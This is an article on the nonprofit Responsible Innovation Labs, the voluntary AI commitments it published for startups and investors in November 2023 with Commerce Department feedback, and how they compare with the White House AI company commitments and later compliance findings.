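# Responsible Innovation Labs, the US Commerce Department and the White House AI commitments

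## Responsible Innovation Labs and the federal AI commitments of 2023

Technology investors and founders set up Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL), a small American nonprofit, in 2021. It focuses on "responsible innovation", by which its founders mean building companies that aim from the outset at returns for society as well as for investors. On 14 November 2023, with feedback from the US Commerce Department, RIL published five voluntary AI commitments for startups and the venture capital firms that fund them. The Biden administration had by then obtained separate voluntary pledges, the White House commitments, from fifteen leading AI companies. President Biden had also just signed an executive order that gave the Commerce Department much of the government's work on AI.

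### The nonprofit and its founders

RIL's three co-founders knew each other through the payments company Stripe. Hemant Taneja was managing partner of General Catalyst, a venture capital firm that invested early in Stripe. Jon Zieger had been Stripe's general counsel and Diede van Lamoen its head of international business, according to a press release from Responsible Innovation Labs (2022). Zieger became RIL's first executive director. He had built Stripe's public policy, legal and compliance teams, according to his speaker biography in Stanford eCorner's *What is Responsible Innovation?* (2021).

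Taneja announced the launch in December 2021, in General Catalyst's *An Open Invitation to Embrace Responsible Innovation* (2021). He argued that venture capitalists had to take responsibility for what their companies did to society because governments could not. He thought regulators lacked a deep understanding of the technology and access to the information behind its decisions, and that an inspector sent to an AI company would find little to look at except servers. This view doesn't rule out working with officials, and it fits RIL's later AI work, which took the form of voluntary commitments by firms.

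RIL filed a tax return for 2021, and Taneja's launch post is from the same year. The website InfluenceWatch, whose profile of RIL is critical of its aims, dates the founding to June 2022, but that is the date of the charter.

The advisory board ratified the charter in June 2022. Its fifteen members included former chief executives of IBM and American Express. Three members, Taneja among them, held posts at General Catalyst. The charter has five "pillars". RIL's tax filing for 2022, as reproduced in Impala's *Responsible Innovation Labs Inc*, lists five values that presumably match them: shared prosperity, sustainability, respect for people, societal responsibility and inclusion.

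General Catalyst published a list of 40 member organizations with the charter, including itself. The members include venture firms such as Bessemer, Khosla and Thrive, the investment offices of Oxford and Princeton universities, and companies such as Grammarly and Warby Parker. The coalition was broad, but part of it came from one founder's own network, as General Catalyst had invested in two other members, Gusto and Guild Education.

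Later counts of the membership vary. The MacArthur Foundation's *Responsible Innovation Labs* (2023), a grant record, describes a coalition of more than 50 companies. RIL itself counted nearly 100 in the filing, but that figure included individual advisors as well as firms that had joined only one of its commitments.

In June 2022 RIL also put its members into working groups to write standards, which it planned to publish by the end of the year. No such standards appear for those months in *Resources*, its newsletter archive. RIL's 2022 publications were mostly advice to founders about the news: an open letter on Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a memo on changes to reproductive rights, and a report on carbon accounting tools.

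RIL responded in the same way to the March 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which held the cash of many startups. It ran a webinar on 28 March called "Risk and Governance - Lessons from SVB and Beyond", listed in Responsible Innovation Labs' *Events*, and in June it turned the material into a guide to treasury management (how a company holds and protects its cash). Taneja had a more prominent part in the crisis itself. He posted a statement of support for the bank that more than 100 investment firms signed. Roof and Anand (2023) covered the episode in *Silicon Valley Bank draws support from 100-plus venture capital and investing firms*. He did that as head of General Catalyst, though, so it shouldn't count as RIL's work.

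### The 2022 memo on the AI Bill of Rights

RIL's earliest known work on federal AI policy is a guidance memo of 6 October 2022. Two days before, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had released its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which Brookings' *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House’s blueprint* describes as a nonbinding roadmap. The Blueprint has five principles:

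- Automated systems should be safe and effective.
- They should not discriminate.
- They should protect people's data.
- People should know when a system is in use and get an explanation of its results.
- People should be able to turn to a human instead, where that is appropriate.

Officials hoped that some of these measures would become law. The announcement, the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), invited policymakers to codify them or use them as a basis for sector-specific guidance.

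Responsible Innovation Labs' *RIL Guidance Memo* (2022) suggested that companies ask whether the Blueprint applied to them, what their own AI principles were, and how they would carry those principles out. It said a company should write down its principles, debate them among its leaders, and share them with employees and customers. The company should then form an ethics review board of outside AI experts, lawyers, engineers and business leaders, ideally with a majority from outside the company. For a first version, the memo suggested three outside experts and two employees. More than half of the memo reproduces the Blueprint's worked examples, which RIL treated as a hint of where legislation and enforcement would come next.

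The memo interprets a public document for companies. It contains no sign that RIL had spoken to anyone in government about the Blueprint, before or after its release. RIL followed federal policy more regularly from July 2023, when it began a weekly AI update. The 1 November edition covered Biden's executive order.

### Money and staff

RIL was very small when it began working on AI, and it grew quickly afterwards. The figures below come from its tax filings, as published in ProPublica's *Responsible Innovation Labs Inc*.

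| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | $614,060 | $289,216 | $324,844 |
| 2022 | $353,253 | $620,151 | $57,946 |
| 2023 | $981,435 | $832,493 | $206,888 |
| 2024 | $2,490,600 | $1,136,191 | $1,561,297 |

Nearly all of RIL's revenue came from donations. At the end of 2022, its net assets covered about five weeks of spending, so the foundation grants it received in 2023 mattered a good deal. In March 2023, the Ford Foundation approved $250,000 through the Hopewell Fund, a nonprofit that receives and manages money for other projects (Ford Foundation, *Core support for Responsible Innovation Labs*, 2023). A second $250,000 went directly to RIL in August (Ford Foundation, *General support to advance responsible innovation*, 2023). The MacArthur Foundation also gave $400,000 over two years in a 2023 grant.

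These three grants total $900,000, equal to about nine tenths of RIL's 2023 revenue. The published figures don't identify donors, and some of the grant money may have stayed on Hopewell's books or counted toward another year, so the share of that revenue that came from foundations is unclear. All three grants were for general support rather than specifically for the startup commitments, although the MacArthur Foundation cited the commitments as an example of RIL's work.

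Gaurab Bansal replaced Zieger as executive director in 2023. RIL paid him $79,833 that year and $260,000 the next, which suggests he arrived only a few months before the startup commitments came out.

### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 Biden hosted seven companies at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed the voluntary commitments in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

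The full July text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Each signatory, meaning a company that publicly agreed to the commitments, made eight pledges:

1. Test models through red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail or cause harm), using both staff and outsiders, for risks that include weapons development, cyberattacks, self-replication and bias.
2. Share information with other companies and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, through a common forum.
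3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, against hackers and insiders.
4. Offer bounties, contests or prizes to outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Develop watermarks or other provenance data so that people can tell when audio or visual content comes from an AI system.
6. Publish a report on each significant new model, with its capabilities, its limitations, the uses it suits and the results of safety tests.
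7. Give priority to research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build advanced AI systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer detection.

Where the pledges mention particular models, they cover only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. Every model already on the market was therefore exempt. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine likewise told its clients in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the commitments would apply only to the next generation of models. Fist (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, pointed out that a new system no more capable than GPT-4 would also be exempt.

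In AGORA's copy of the fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies promise security testing "of their AI systems before their release", with no mention of a threshold.

The September signatories made the same eight pledges with a different threshold. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) defined the relevant models as those more powerful than the signing company's own best model. This rule was stricter for a company well behind OpenAI because its first real improvement counted, whereas under the July wording it could have released a series of improved models without any of them counting. The September text also adds a line recognizing that "different AI actors have different responsibilities" depending on their role in developing AI, and it asks testers to look at particular dangers only where they are relevant to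 the model. Both changes make sense for a group that included Salesforce and Adobe, which mainly sell software to businesses and designers.

Neither text sets a penalty for a company that breaks its commitments or names an outside body to check compliance. The companies intended the pledges to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, and the administration called them "only a first step" toward binding obligations. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary from the AI governance research group GovAI, pointed out that companies promised to test their models but that the text did not settle how bad results should affect the decision to release one. GovAI also thought it was unclear how much force voluntary commitments would ultimately have.

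### Why the Commerce Department mattered

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was one of the administration's main representatives to the AI companies. She stood with Biden at the July announcement, and she and the White House chief of staff, Jeff Zients, convened the September signatories, according to the White House fact sheet for the September event. The fact sheet called the commitments "an important bridge to government action". In a newsletter that autumn, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2023) credited her with having "helped to secure" the July pledges. The department was describing its own head and gave no details of what she did, but her presence at both events makes some involvement likely.

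The department also had the technical staff. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had released the AI Risk Management Framework about six months before the July announcement, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). The framework is voluntary guidance on finding and managing the risks of AI systems. The White House commitments mention it as an example of the shared standards that signatories might adopt.

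Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, added a long list of duties. The text is in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). NIST had 270 days to write a companion to its framework for generative AI and guidelines for red-teaming. Other parts of the department had to:

- report on ways to label and detect AI-generated content,
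- consult the public about powerful models whose weights anyone can download,
- propose rules under which American cloud providers would report foreign customers' large training runs,
- advise patent examiners on inventions made with AI.

Most of this was guidance and study. The main exception was a reporting requirement, which Biden based on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Within 90 days the Secretary of Commerce had to require companies developing "dual-use foundation models" to tell the government about their training plans, their protection of model weights and the results of their red-team tests. The order defined these as broadly capable models, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. (The order lasted until 20 January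 2025, when a later order revoked it, according to a statutory note in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.)

Until the department set its own technical criteria, the requirement applied to any model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A separate rule covered computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. A cluster with that capacity, running at full theoretical speed, would take about eleven and a half days to reach the model threshold, and real training runs are less efficient. Only a company with a very large budget could train a model above that threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, so a well-funded biology startup might have reached it.

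Most startups were far below either figure, since they typically build products on another company's model. The order mentions startups mainly as businesses to help. For example, it directed the Commerce Department to bring them into the new National Semiconductor Technology Center and to offer them data and technical assistance. It left their own testing of AI products to existing law and voluntary commitments. RIL published its commitments for startups fifteen days after Biden signed the order.

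## How the Commerce Department contributed to the startup commitments

RIL began work on the startup commitments in April 2023, according to Taneja, three months before the White House announced the first seven signatories to its own AI commitments. That summer, RIL described its plans in *Responsible AI Coalition*, an overview for possible contributors. It wanted to write a "practical decision guide and accountability mechanism" for startups building AI and the investors funding them. RIL argued that plenty of AI initiatives were already under way but none focused enough on startups.

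The core working group had twenty members, who met every week through the summer to review progress and suggestions from a wider group of investors, executives, founders, academics and civil society groups. Six came from General Catalyst or RIL, including Taneja, Zieger and Jama Adams, then RIL's interim executive director. Most of the others worked at technology companies, from Meta to startups such as Hive and Hippocratic AI.

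Most of the group's goals were about being useful to startups, but RIL also hoped to influence regulation from the start. One goal was to "inform and build space for effective, evidence-based regulation", and RIL planned to recommend ways to regulate the industry and to release a policy statement with the protocol in September. But it named no federal agency among the participants, the contributors or the long list of organizations that had offered help, which included the Ford Foundation, McKinsey and the Business Roundtable. If the Commerce Department had been involved by then, RIL had an obvious reason to mention it, though officials might have preferred not to be named in a recruiting document.

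### Members with links to the government

Four members of the group had federal ties. Aneesh Chopra had been the first US chief technology officer and by 2023 was president of the company CareJourney. Michelle Lee, the group's closest link to the Commerce Department, had been under secretary of commerce for intellectual property and director of the patent office. In that job she advised the president through the commerce secretary, according to a biography from the U.S. House of Representatives (2019). The biography already describes her as a former official, so by 2023 she had been out of the job for at least four years.

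Paula Goldman of Salesforce and Navrina Singh of Credo AI sat on the National AI Advisory Committee, but they did not represent the U.S. Department of Commerce there. Although the department appointed the committee's first 27 members in 2022 and NIST handles its administration, the members are outside experts from companies, universities and nonprofits who advise the president and a White House AI office. Chopra did not join until 2024, when the department announced four new members.

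Judging by the jobs RIL listed, none of the twenty members was a serving federal official. Chopra and Lee knew how the government worked and probably whom to contact, but their membership doesn't show that the Commerce Department took part in the drafting.

Three members of the working group came from companies that also signed the White House commitments. Liane Lovitt was a senior policy analyst at Anthropic, Chloé Bakalar was Meta's chief ethicist, and Goldman was Salesforce's chief ethical and human use officer. RIL also said that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the project and were contributing to the draft. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI made their White House pledges in July and Salesforce in September, at about the time the working group was meeting. Ideas from the White House text could have reached RIL through company staff, without the Commerce Department's help. But there is no public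 evidence that Lovitt, Bakalar or Goldman worked on their employers' pledges.

### From the planned parts to the published headings

RIL had divided the protocol into five parts by the time it wrote the overview. The published headings below come from *Responsible Innovation Lab*, a Ben's Bites newsletter item on the launch.

| Planned, summer 2023 | Published, 14 November 2023 |
| --- | --- |
| Commitment to Responsible AI | Secure organizational buy-in on responsible AI |
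| Appropriate Transparency | Foster trust through transparency |
| Forecasting AI Risks & Benefits | Forecast AI risks & benefits |
| Auditing & Evidence of Trustworthiness | Audit and test to ensure product safety |
| Continual Improvement | Make regular and ongoing improvements |

The topics and their order are the same, and most of the edits turned nouns into instructions. The fourth heading changed most, from evidence of trustworthiness to product safety. An editor trying to write plainly for founders could have made that change without any official suggesting it. The new heading does resemble "Ensuring Products are Safe", which the White House fact sheets put at the top of their list, but the Commerce Department favored the word "trustworthy". Three days after the launch, the director of NIST (2023) told a workshop that the department would help build "a new measurement science for trustworthy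 AI".

RIL had made the change by September, when the news site Axios described a commitment to "audit and test for product safety". The five topics were therefore in place before the first public sign of any contact with the department, and the fourth had its new wording at least six weeks before the launch, so officials probably didn't design the framework. Their feedback may have had more effect on the detailed text under each heading, but no earlier draft of that text seems to be public for comparison.

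The policy statement seems to have been dropped. Press reports from November describe the commitments and the longer protocol, but no recommendations for regulators.

### Feedback, partnership or agreement

Several reporters called the project a partnership with the Commerce Department, a word that can mean feedback, co-authorship, endorsement or a government agreement. Officials who give feedback comment on a plan or draft, but the drafters can ignore them. Co-authors write part of the text or have to approve it. Endorsers publicly support a text, whoever wrote it. In a government agreement, the government is a party that signs the text or at least negotiates and accepts the promises, as the White House did with its fifteen companies.

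In a September statement for Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing*, an unnamed senior official said that the Commerce Department had "provided feedback to Responsible Innovation Labs regarding our Department's priorities". Taken literally, this means that officials told RIL what the department cared about in AI, which is much less than editing a draft line by line. The official didn't say what those priorities were, which office had spoken to RIL, or whether RIL had changed anything as a result.

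The official also said the department was helping because voluntary commitments were "critical first steps that can serve as a bridge to regulation". About two weeks earlier, the administration had used nearly the same phrase for its own commitments in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The department apparently saw RIL's project as part of the same policy, though its own role in the project was much smaller.

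*Fortune* made the strongest claims about the government's role when it covered the plan on 3 October, the day Taneja presented it at the magazine's CEO Initiative conference. Confino (2023), in *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage “responsible” AI use*, wrote that the US government would "enter into a voluntary agreement with leading venture capital firms". Confino also called the plan a "joint effort" between RIL and the department, but cited no document or official for either claim.

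The *Fortune* article's only direct quotation from a Commerce spokesperson, about being "encouraged" to see investors and startups rallying around such efforts, repeats the last sentence of the statement in Axios word for word. The article otherwise relies on the department's earlier confirmation that it had given feedback. *Fortune* therefore had no new evidence from the government, and the evidence it had supports a weaker claim than the one it made. Later in the article, Confino wrote that RIL was going a step beyond the big AI companies' own industry group by "immediately soliciting input from a government agency". That phrase fairly describes feedback, but it is hard to reconcile with a government agreement.

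Commerce Secretary Raimondo spoke at the same conference that day. The magazine's report of her session, *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on her working group with China* (Schwartz, 2023), covers trade talks, semiconductor subsidies and investment screening, but doesn't mention RIL. This is only weak evidence, because a short news story leaves a lot out. Still, an agreement between her department and leading venture capital firms would have been an obvious thing to announce to an audience of chief executives.

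The word "agreement" may simply have come from the signing. Investors voluntarily signed RIL's text, but the government did not. Bloomberg used the word in this sense on 14 November, in a story that InvestmentNews republished as *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups*. The story reported that RIL had "consulted with" academics, civil society organizations and the Commerce Department while drafting the text.

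Consultation is close to feedback and much weaker than co-authorship. The White House listed twenty countries, including Kenya and Chile, that it had consulted while developing its own commitments, but this did not make the commitments a joint effort with those countries.

Other accounts of the launch described the department's role more loosely. In *5 Steps Your Business Needs to Take to Build Responsible AI*, an article for the business magazine *Inc.*, Sherry wrote that RIL had "partnered" with the department to develop the protocol. Axios reported "a new partnership" between RIL, venture capital firms and the department. But in the same story, Bansal called the commitments "industry-driven" and said RIL had spoken with Biden administration officials a number of times before releasing the protocol. His account suggests more than a single exchange but doesn't show who wrote what.

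RIL told the *San Francisco Chronicle*, in a report republished by GovTech, that it had developed the commitments "with feedback from the Department of Commerce" and from AI experts in industry, academia and civil society. RIL stood to gain from claiming a bigger government role. Shahin Farshchi, a partner at the venture firm Lux Capital, told Axios that people would adopt AI widely if they felt assured about it, and that the way to get there was "to be engaged with the government and the regulators". But RIL and the department both described the department's role as feedback. Only reporters described a joint effort, so it is much more likely that the department just gave feedback.

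On launch day, Taneja credited RIL's team with making room for feedback from both the White House and the Commerce Department. There is less evidence for the White House's feedback, because the Commerce Department confirmed its own but no White House statement seems to do the same. Neither Taneja nor Bansal said who had commented or on what. White House feedback is still plausible, since Bansal had worked there, according to his LinkedIn profile, and the "administration officials" he mentioned could include White House staff.

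The two sides also hoped for different things from the commitments. The Commerce official spoke of a bridge to regulation, but Axios reported that the project was partly about "heading off top-down government regulation" that some investors feared would hurt innovation and their returns. A person close to the project told Confino that another motive was to stop AI rules from favoring the biggest companies. Taneja thought the president's executive order, then mostly reporting requirements, might grow into rules that slowed American companies. He urged investors to work with Washington instead of fighting it.

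These aims can coexist for a while, since a voluntary standard might both delay a law and serve as its first draft. But they make it less likely that the two sides wrote the commitments together. A department that wanted regulation and investors who hoped to avoid it could both welcome a general, nonbinding text much more easily than they could write a detailed one together.

### The launch in San Francisco

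RIL released the commitments on 14 November 2023 at an event space in San Francisco's South of Market district. Raimondo was in the city that week for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. She spoke briefly to the press, took no questions, and then joined venture capitalists and startup leaders for a private roundtable, according to the *Chronicle* report in GovTech.

Raimondo, a former venture capitalist, presented the startup commitments as building on the White House commitments. "We can't just have (those commitments) from the biggest AI companies," she said, and they had to be "throughout the ecosystem". The executive order's mandatory evaluations, InvestmentNews noted, would apply only to firms building the most powerful models, so the government had few other ways to reach startups at the time.

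Her written statement placed RIL's work within Biden's "all-hands-on-deck approach" to AI and said that voluntary commitments like RIL's "demonstrate important leadership from the private sector". This public endorsement by a cabinet secretary carries more weight than the unnamed official's statement in September, but it applies to the project in general. In her reported remarks, she did not vouch for any particular commitment or anything in the protocol, and she credited the private sector without claiming any credit for her department.

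Bloomberg reported beforehand that RIL would discuss the commitments with Raimondo at the roundtable, but no account of what anyone said there seems to be public. Raimondo also led another roundtable on 14 November, with India's commerce minister, and its guests also included venture capital executives and startup founders. That event, which the U.S. Department of Commerce described in its newsletter, had separate hosts and was about technology cooperation between the United States and India. A report that Raimondo met venture capitalists on that date may therefore not be about the RIL event.

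### What the department published

Neither a Commerce Department press release about the startup commitments nor a published version of the feedback has turned up. The department did issue summaries of Raimondo's meetings that week with China's commerce minister and Thailand's prime minister. On 17 November, the director of NIST told the workshop audience that the government's approach combined "ambitious voluntary measures", including domestic commitments, with technical standards and evaluations. In explaining why Raimondo was in San Francisco, the director cited the APEC meeting and her talks there with foreign officials but did not mention RIL.

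The U.S. Department of Commerce's year-end list, *Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Highlights Key 2023 Department Accomplishments* (2023), also omits RIL. Its AI entry covers NIST's risk framework, the executive order and the new US AI Safety Institute. The omission is weak evidence about the department's role, because the list also leaves out the White House commitments, in which Raimondo had a far more visible part. The lack of a press release is stronger evidence. If the department had co-written the commitments or entered an agreement with the investors, it would normally have announced that under its own name, as the White House did in July and September. It would have had less reason to make an announcement if it had only commented on someone else's project.

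The comments may still exist in emails or meeting notes. The department has released a redacted version of *Secretary Raimondo's October 2023 Daily Calendar*, which covers the month before the launch, but it can at most show that a meeting took place. Learning what officials asked for would require the correspondence between RIL and the department, which a Freedom of Information Act request might produce.

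## The startup commitments compared with the White House commitments

Raimondo presented the startup commitments as extending the White House commitments to the rest of the industry. That is accurate for safety testing and public disclosure, but they have little in common on most other points, because the White House dealt with companies that train the most powerful models, while RIL wrote for young companies and their investors.

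RIL chose this audience deliberately. Bansal told Axios that larger companies had plenty of ways to practice responsible innovation, but that these were impractical for early-stage startups. Lauren Wagner, an RIL adviser, told Confino that big companies have responsible AI teams with PhDs on staff, and that "early-stage companies don't have that".

### The five commitments and the protocol

The commitments are general, and RIL put the practical advice into the 15-page Responsible AI Protocol. Sherry described its steps in some detail, and so did RIL's Jama Adams, in *A better way to build*, the outline of a conference session. Together they give this picture:

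1. Organizational buy-in. The company sets internal rules for AI and holds a recurring meeting, which RIL calls a "Responsible A.I. Key Stakeholder Forum", with people from every part of the business. Bansal's reasoning was that risk grows when departments work in isolation.
2. Transparency. The company documents how it builds and adopts AI systems. RIL suggests publishing a value statement, which explains how the company intends to use AI, what could go wrong and what it is doing about that. RIL also suggests a model card, a short document on a model's uses and safety tests, for each new version.
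3. Forecasting risks and benefits. The company looks at a model's reliability, security, bias and data, and uses the results when it decides what to build.
4. Auditing and testing. The company checks its system's outputs for errors and discrimination, and runs red-team tests. It keeps people involved in decisions that rely on AI and limits uses beyond the stated ones.
5. Ongoing improvement. The company collects feedback, repeats its forecasts and tests as its use of AI changes, and tells the people affected what it has changed.

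Much of this is optional. According to Sherry, founders "should consider" publishing a value statement, so a startup could follow the protocol and publish very little. Confino's October article described stricter terms, under which signatories would disclose safety evaluations and submit to regular audits. "Submit" suggests an outside auditor, but the November accounts describe companies testing their own products. RIL may have softened the plan, or Confino may have described it imprecisely.

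### What investors agreed to do

According to Sherry, investors promised to encourage the companies they had invested in to adopt the protocol, and to take it into account in their due diligence before investing in a company.

Both promises are easy to keep. An investor who raised the protocol at one meeting and then funded a startup that ignored it would arguably have kept both. Investors also lose much of their influence once they have invested. Axios noted in September that venture firms don't usually control their portfolio companies, although several firms together may hold a majority of the shares.

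The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2024), which advises startups, expected the promises to matter more than that. Three months after the launch, it told clients that signatories would look for clear risk forecasts, detailed testing plans, red-teaming and evidence of internal governance, and that startups would have to put more resources into explaining their products.

One signatory, Radical Ventures, has published the tool it uses for this kind of check. Morris and Rosenberg describe it in *Underwriting Responsible AI* as a risk register. The investor scores each threat by its likelihood and the harm it would do, under three headings: social and ethical impact, regulatory compliance, and technical risk. The tool then suggests ways to reduce the risk, and the investor can make sure the startup will have enough money to carry them out. Radical built the tool from its existing process, so it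 is better evidence of what due diligence on AI can look like than of any change RIL brought about.

General Catalyst also says it has made assessing AI companies' ethical and operational risks "a routine part" of due diligence, a claim Bhargava made while testifying to a House committee on the firm's behalf.

### Who signed

Reports from launch day give the number 35 but differ on what it refers to. Axios wrote of 35 investors, Sherry of 35 venture capital firms, and GovTech of 35 "companies and investor groups". Taneja counted more than 35 venture firms and more than 15 other companies that day, for a total of at least 50 signatories. The 35 were probably the investors alone, and GovTech's description was probably slightly imprecise.

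The number grew quickly. Venture Daily's *Top VC Firms Unite to Create Protocol* counted more than 40 venture firms the day after the launch, as did PYMNTS (2023). By February 2024 Lowenstein Sandler put the total at over 100, but that figure covers "venture capital funds and others in the technology industry", so it doesn't show that the number of investors tripled.

Taneja named 21 signatories, including the Ford Foundation, which was also funding RIL. Three others, Arthur, Credo AI and Generation Investment Management, had people in the working group, as did General Catalyst. Inflection AI is the only company on his list that had also signed the White House commitments. The list was partial, so other companies may have signed both.

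### The two sets side by side

| | White House commitments | Startup commitments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signatories | 15 AI companies in 2023, and Apple in 2024 | About 35 investors and at least 15 other companies at launch; over 100 signatories by February 2024 |
| Systems covered | Generative models above a capability threshold, where a pledge mentions particular models | Startups' AI products, with no known capability threshold |
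| Testing | Red-teaming by staff and outsiders, with attention to listed dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks | Audits for errors and bias, and red-teaming |
| Security | Protection of unreleased model weights, insider-threat programs, rewards for reporting flaws | General priority for privacy and security |
| Disclosure | A public report on each significant new model above the threshold; watermarks or other provenance data | Documentation, with a suggested value statement and model cards |
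| Government's role | Secured and announced the pledges | Gave feedback and endorsed the project |
| Enforcement | No penalty or outside check | No penalty or outside check; signatories police themselves |

Four White House pledges have no equivalent in any public account of RIL's text. These are sharing information about dangers with governments and other companies, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-generated audio and images, and building AI to help with problems such as climate change. Two more are partly matched. RIL wanted startups to prioritize security but apparently said nothing specific about model weights, and it wanted them to check for bias, which is less than the White House pledge to prioritize research on it. The protocol is 15 pages long, and the summaries may omit details that would narrow some of these gaps.

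Some of the omissions make sense. For example, a startup that rents access to another company's model has no weights to protect. The omission of watermarks is harder to explain, since small companies also make image and voice generators, and a fake voice does the same damage regardless of who made the software.

RIL's text also addressed investors, whereas the White House asked nothing of them. The White House threshold exempted every model already on the market, while RIL's advice applied to products regardless of how capable the underlying model was, which is a more useful scope for most startups.

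### A hypothetical hiring tool

Suppose a ten-person company sells software that ranks job applicants with a language model rented from a large developer. This is the kind of business RIL had in mind.

If this company signed the White House commitments, very little would change. It trains no models, so it has no weights to guard and no new model that could cross either version of the threshold. The watermarking pledge covers audio and visual content, so it wouldn't apply to a ranked list. The developer might be a signatory and might publish bias tests of its general model, but those tests wouldn't show how the software treats applicants for a nursing job in Ohio.

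The startup commitments would give the company a fair amount to do. Its stakeholder forum could be a meeting of all ten people. They would write down the obvious risks: the software might rank women or older applicants lower, customers might reject people without reading their applications, and the developer might change the model. They could then test the software on pairs of résumés that are identical except for the name. A consistent difference in scores would show a bias. They could tell customers to have a person make the final decision, forbid them to use the software for layoffs, and repeat the tests after each model update. The model card would be harder to write. The company could describe its own tests and the intended use, but it would probably know little about the data used to train the rented model.

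Suppose the test does find a bias, a week before a large customer is due to sign a contract. No public account of the protocol gives a pass mark or a result that would oblige the company to withhold the product. GovAI found the same problem in the White House text. An investor who had signed the startup commitments could ask about the test and still put money in after hearing the answer. The binding rule here would be employment discrimination law, which applied to the company regardless of the commitments.

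### Objections and replies

The best-known reaction came from Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, who reposted the announcement on X with only the words "Absolutely not". Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* (2023) described the post as part of a wider split among investors over whether AI needs its own rules. A month after the launch, Andreessen's firm announced that it would donate to members of Congress who shared its support for technology.

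According to PYMNTS, some people in AI pulled out of meetings with venture capitalists because they thought such statements endangered open-source research and contributed to regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the largest companies. One chief executive called the signatories a "very helpful list to not accept money from". Signing therefore had some drawback for the investors, which counts slightly in their favor, since critics would hardly have boycotted them over a completely empty promise.

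Taneja replied the next day. He stressed the importance of open source, said that internal governance was different from regulation, and promised to help the government hear from founders at every stage "rather than just companies with massive resources". His reply is a decent answer to concerns about regulatory capture, because officials will hear mainly from the biggest companies if startups and their investors stay away from Washington. It is less reassuring for founders who feared that voluntary commitments would become law, because the Commerce Department had called such commitments a bridge to regulation.

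Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research group Fast.AI, objected to the fourth commitment, "audit and test to ensure product safety". He wrote that nobody can "ensure" the safety of a general-purpose model and that trying to do so is likely to make it less safe. Howard has a point about the word "ensure", because a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to test them all. The objection is weaker against a product with one job, like the hiring tool. Bansal told Sherry, "There's no such thing as perfect," and the protocol's steps are about finding and reducing risks, which is a more modest aim than the heading implies.

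Many of the critics PYMNTS covered thought investors were unqualified to audit AI models. That criticism is partly wrong, because RIL wanted startups to do the auditing and investors to ask about it. Still, investors who can't judge the answers won't gain much by asking. Ben's Bites complained of vague definitions and a limiting approach to testing. The protocol's concrete steps address some of the vagueness, but it apparently doesn't specify how much testing is enough.

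Bansal said founders and investors would enforce the commitments by watching each other. Founders would be "looking to the signatories to make sure that they're following through", he said in the Bloomberg story that InvestmentNews republished, "and vice versa". This seems optimistic. A founder rarely sees how an investor vets other companies, and has good reason not to annoy someone who may fund the next round. Investors are better placed to ask questions, but a startup that dislikes them can go to a firm that hasn't signed. Responsible Innovation Labs' *Overview* had called the planned protocol an "accountability mechanism", yet the launch coverage mentions no reporting duty, complaints process or way to remove a signatory.

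Another charge was that the commitments were meant to head off regulation, rather than to build the bridge to it that the Commerce official had described. The signatories themselves disagreed. Ganesh Bell of Insight Partners told Venture Daily, "This is not regulation." In the same article, Shahin Farshchi of Lux Capital said he expected that "the output of the community will be regulation" that would make AI safe and help it advance. Taneja's view was closer to Bell's, telling MeriTalk that the task was "much more about governance, self-regulation, and re-establishing trust". So the charge is fair for some of the investors, but the department and at least one signatory did hope the commitments would lead to regulation.

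### Evidence on compliance

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is an outside assessment of all sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments. It split the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators in the White House's own words, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. A company earned a point if the researchers could find, by the end of 2024, documents it had published showing that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6%. The whole team settled the rest.

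The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6%. But six of the seven July companies also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the September average. Being a large frontier developer probably mattered more than signing early, although a single company is weak evidence for this.

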